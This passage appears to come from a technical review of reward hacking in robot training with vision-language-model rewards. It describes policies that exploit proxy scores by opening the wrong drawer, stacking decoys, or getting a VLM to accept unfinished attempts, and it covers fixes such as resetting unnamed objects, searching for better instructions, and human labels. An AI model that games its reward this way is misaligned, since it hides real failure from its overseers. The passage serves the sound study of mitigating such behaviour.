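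When the check gives a warning, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so less training only made the increase smaller. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but this made the ranking worse because Robometer gave the correct attempts a higher score under the wrong instruction.

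Their solution is to remove the visual evidence that raises the score when a robot moves the wrong object. After each attempt, a program restores the recorded scene in the simulator, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt looks like one that achieved nothing.

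On the drawer task, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the score of successes. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and no decoy stacks remained. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained on the original scores.

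Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit comes from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The method needs a simulator and a list of the objects each instruction names, but no labels. An engineer with access to the simulator's state could often write a test for true completion instead, and such a test worked equally well on the drawer task. The method's main benefit is that the same procedure can replace many separate tests. It could cause problems if the robot has to move an object that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, if "put the corn in the pot" requires taking off the lid first,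 the program would put the lid back on and hide the corn.

### Rewriting the instruction

Engineers who train on a real robot can change the question they ask the VLM, though they can't move objects back in a recorded video. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM's yes-or-no judgment of success as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often labeled attempts successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

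Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to find a better instruction before the robot starts to practise. A person labels the frames in which the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at different frames, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM looks at the mistakes the current instruction causes and proposes a new one. The program keeps the new instruction if it has a higher value of

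$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

Each search takes 100 rounds, and the program picks the best result from ten searches.

For the task of moving a can, the VLM accepted all the finished clips with the original instruction, but also 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones. With the best new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips, but only 68.8 percent of the finished ones. This raised the formula's score from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM always answer "no" would score almost as much, 1.000, so the method needs several searches. The formula penalizes false positives heavily because a policy can exploit them, while missed successes only slow its learning.

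The instructions the program found often describe the objects and state what counts as success. Some are inaccurate but still work well. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because, next to the gripper, the stick looks red to the VLM.

Policies trained with these instructions did better than those trained with the original ones in most simulated tests, with success rates up to 40 percent higher. The team also tried RoboReward on four of the simulated tasks, with hardly any success. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction led to about the same success rate as a hand-written test. After about 100 attempts, the policy was 20 percent more successful than one trained with the original instruction.

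Demo2Reward needs 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations per task and no further training of the VLM. The false-positive rate of zero was measured on the same three demonstrations the program used in its search, so it may be higher on new attempts. All three demonstrations were successful, so although their unfinished clips can help keep the VLM from accepting a task too early, they contain no examples of a robot opening the wrong drawer. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction may stop working if the scene changes after the demonstrations. So far, the method handles only yes-or-no rewards.

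### Asking people again during training

People can also label what the robot does as its behaviour changes. For this reason, people kept making comparisons during training in the 2017 preference system. Labelling all 5,040 attempts at five seconds each would take seven hours. Asking only about the highest-scoring attempts, as RAQ does with images, would probably reveal the drawer problem quickly. In Luo and colleagues' second layout, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

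Luo and colleagues also tested how much labels help. They trained a small success classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Three-quarters of these came from earlier training experiments, so the data included what robots do when they practise with different rewards. When training started from the policy in the second layout, using this classifier raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not improve results further.

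At five seconds per answer, a person could provide 384 labels in about half an hour. For one robot and one cabinet, a classifier trained on those labels worked better than a reward model trained on a million videos. But the classifier works only for this task, and the robot has to make the attempts before anyone can label them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that after this kind of correction, the best policy for the corrected reward has at least as high a true reward as the starting policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. However, the guarantee covers only what the true reward measures. If the true reward counts only successes, a robot that opens the right drawer more often may also open the wrong one more often without violating the guarantee.
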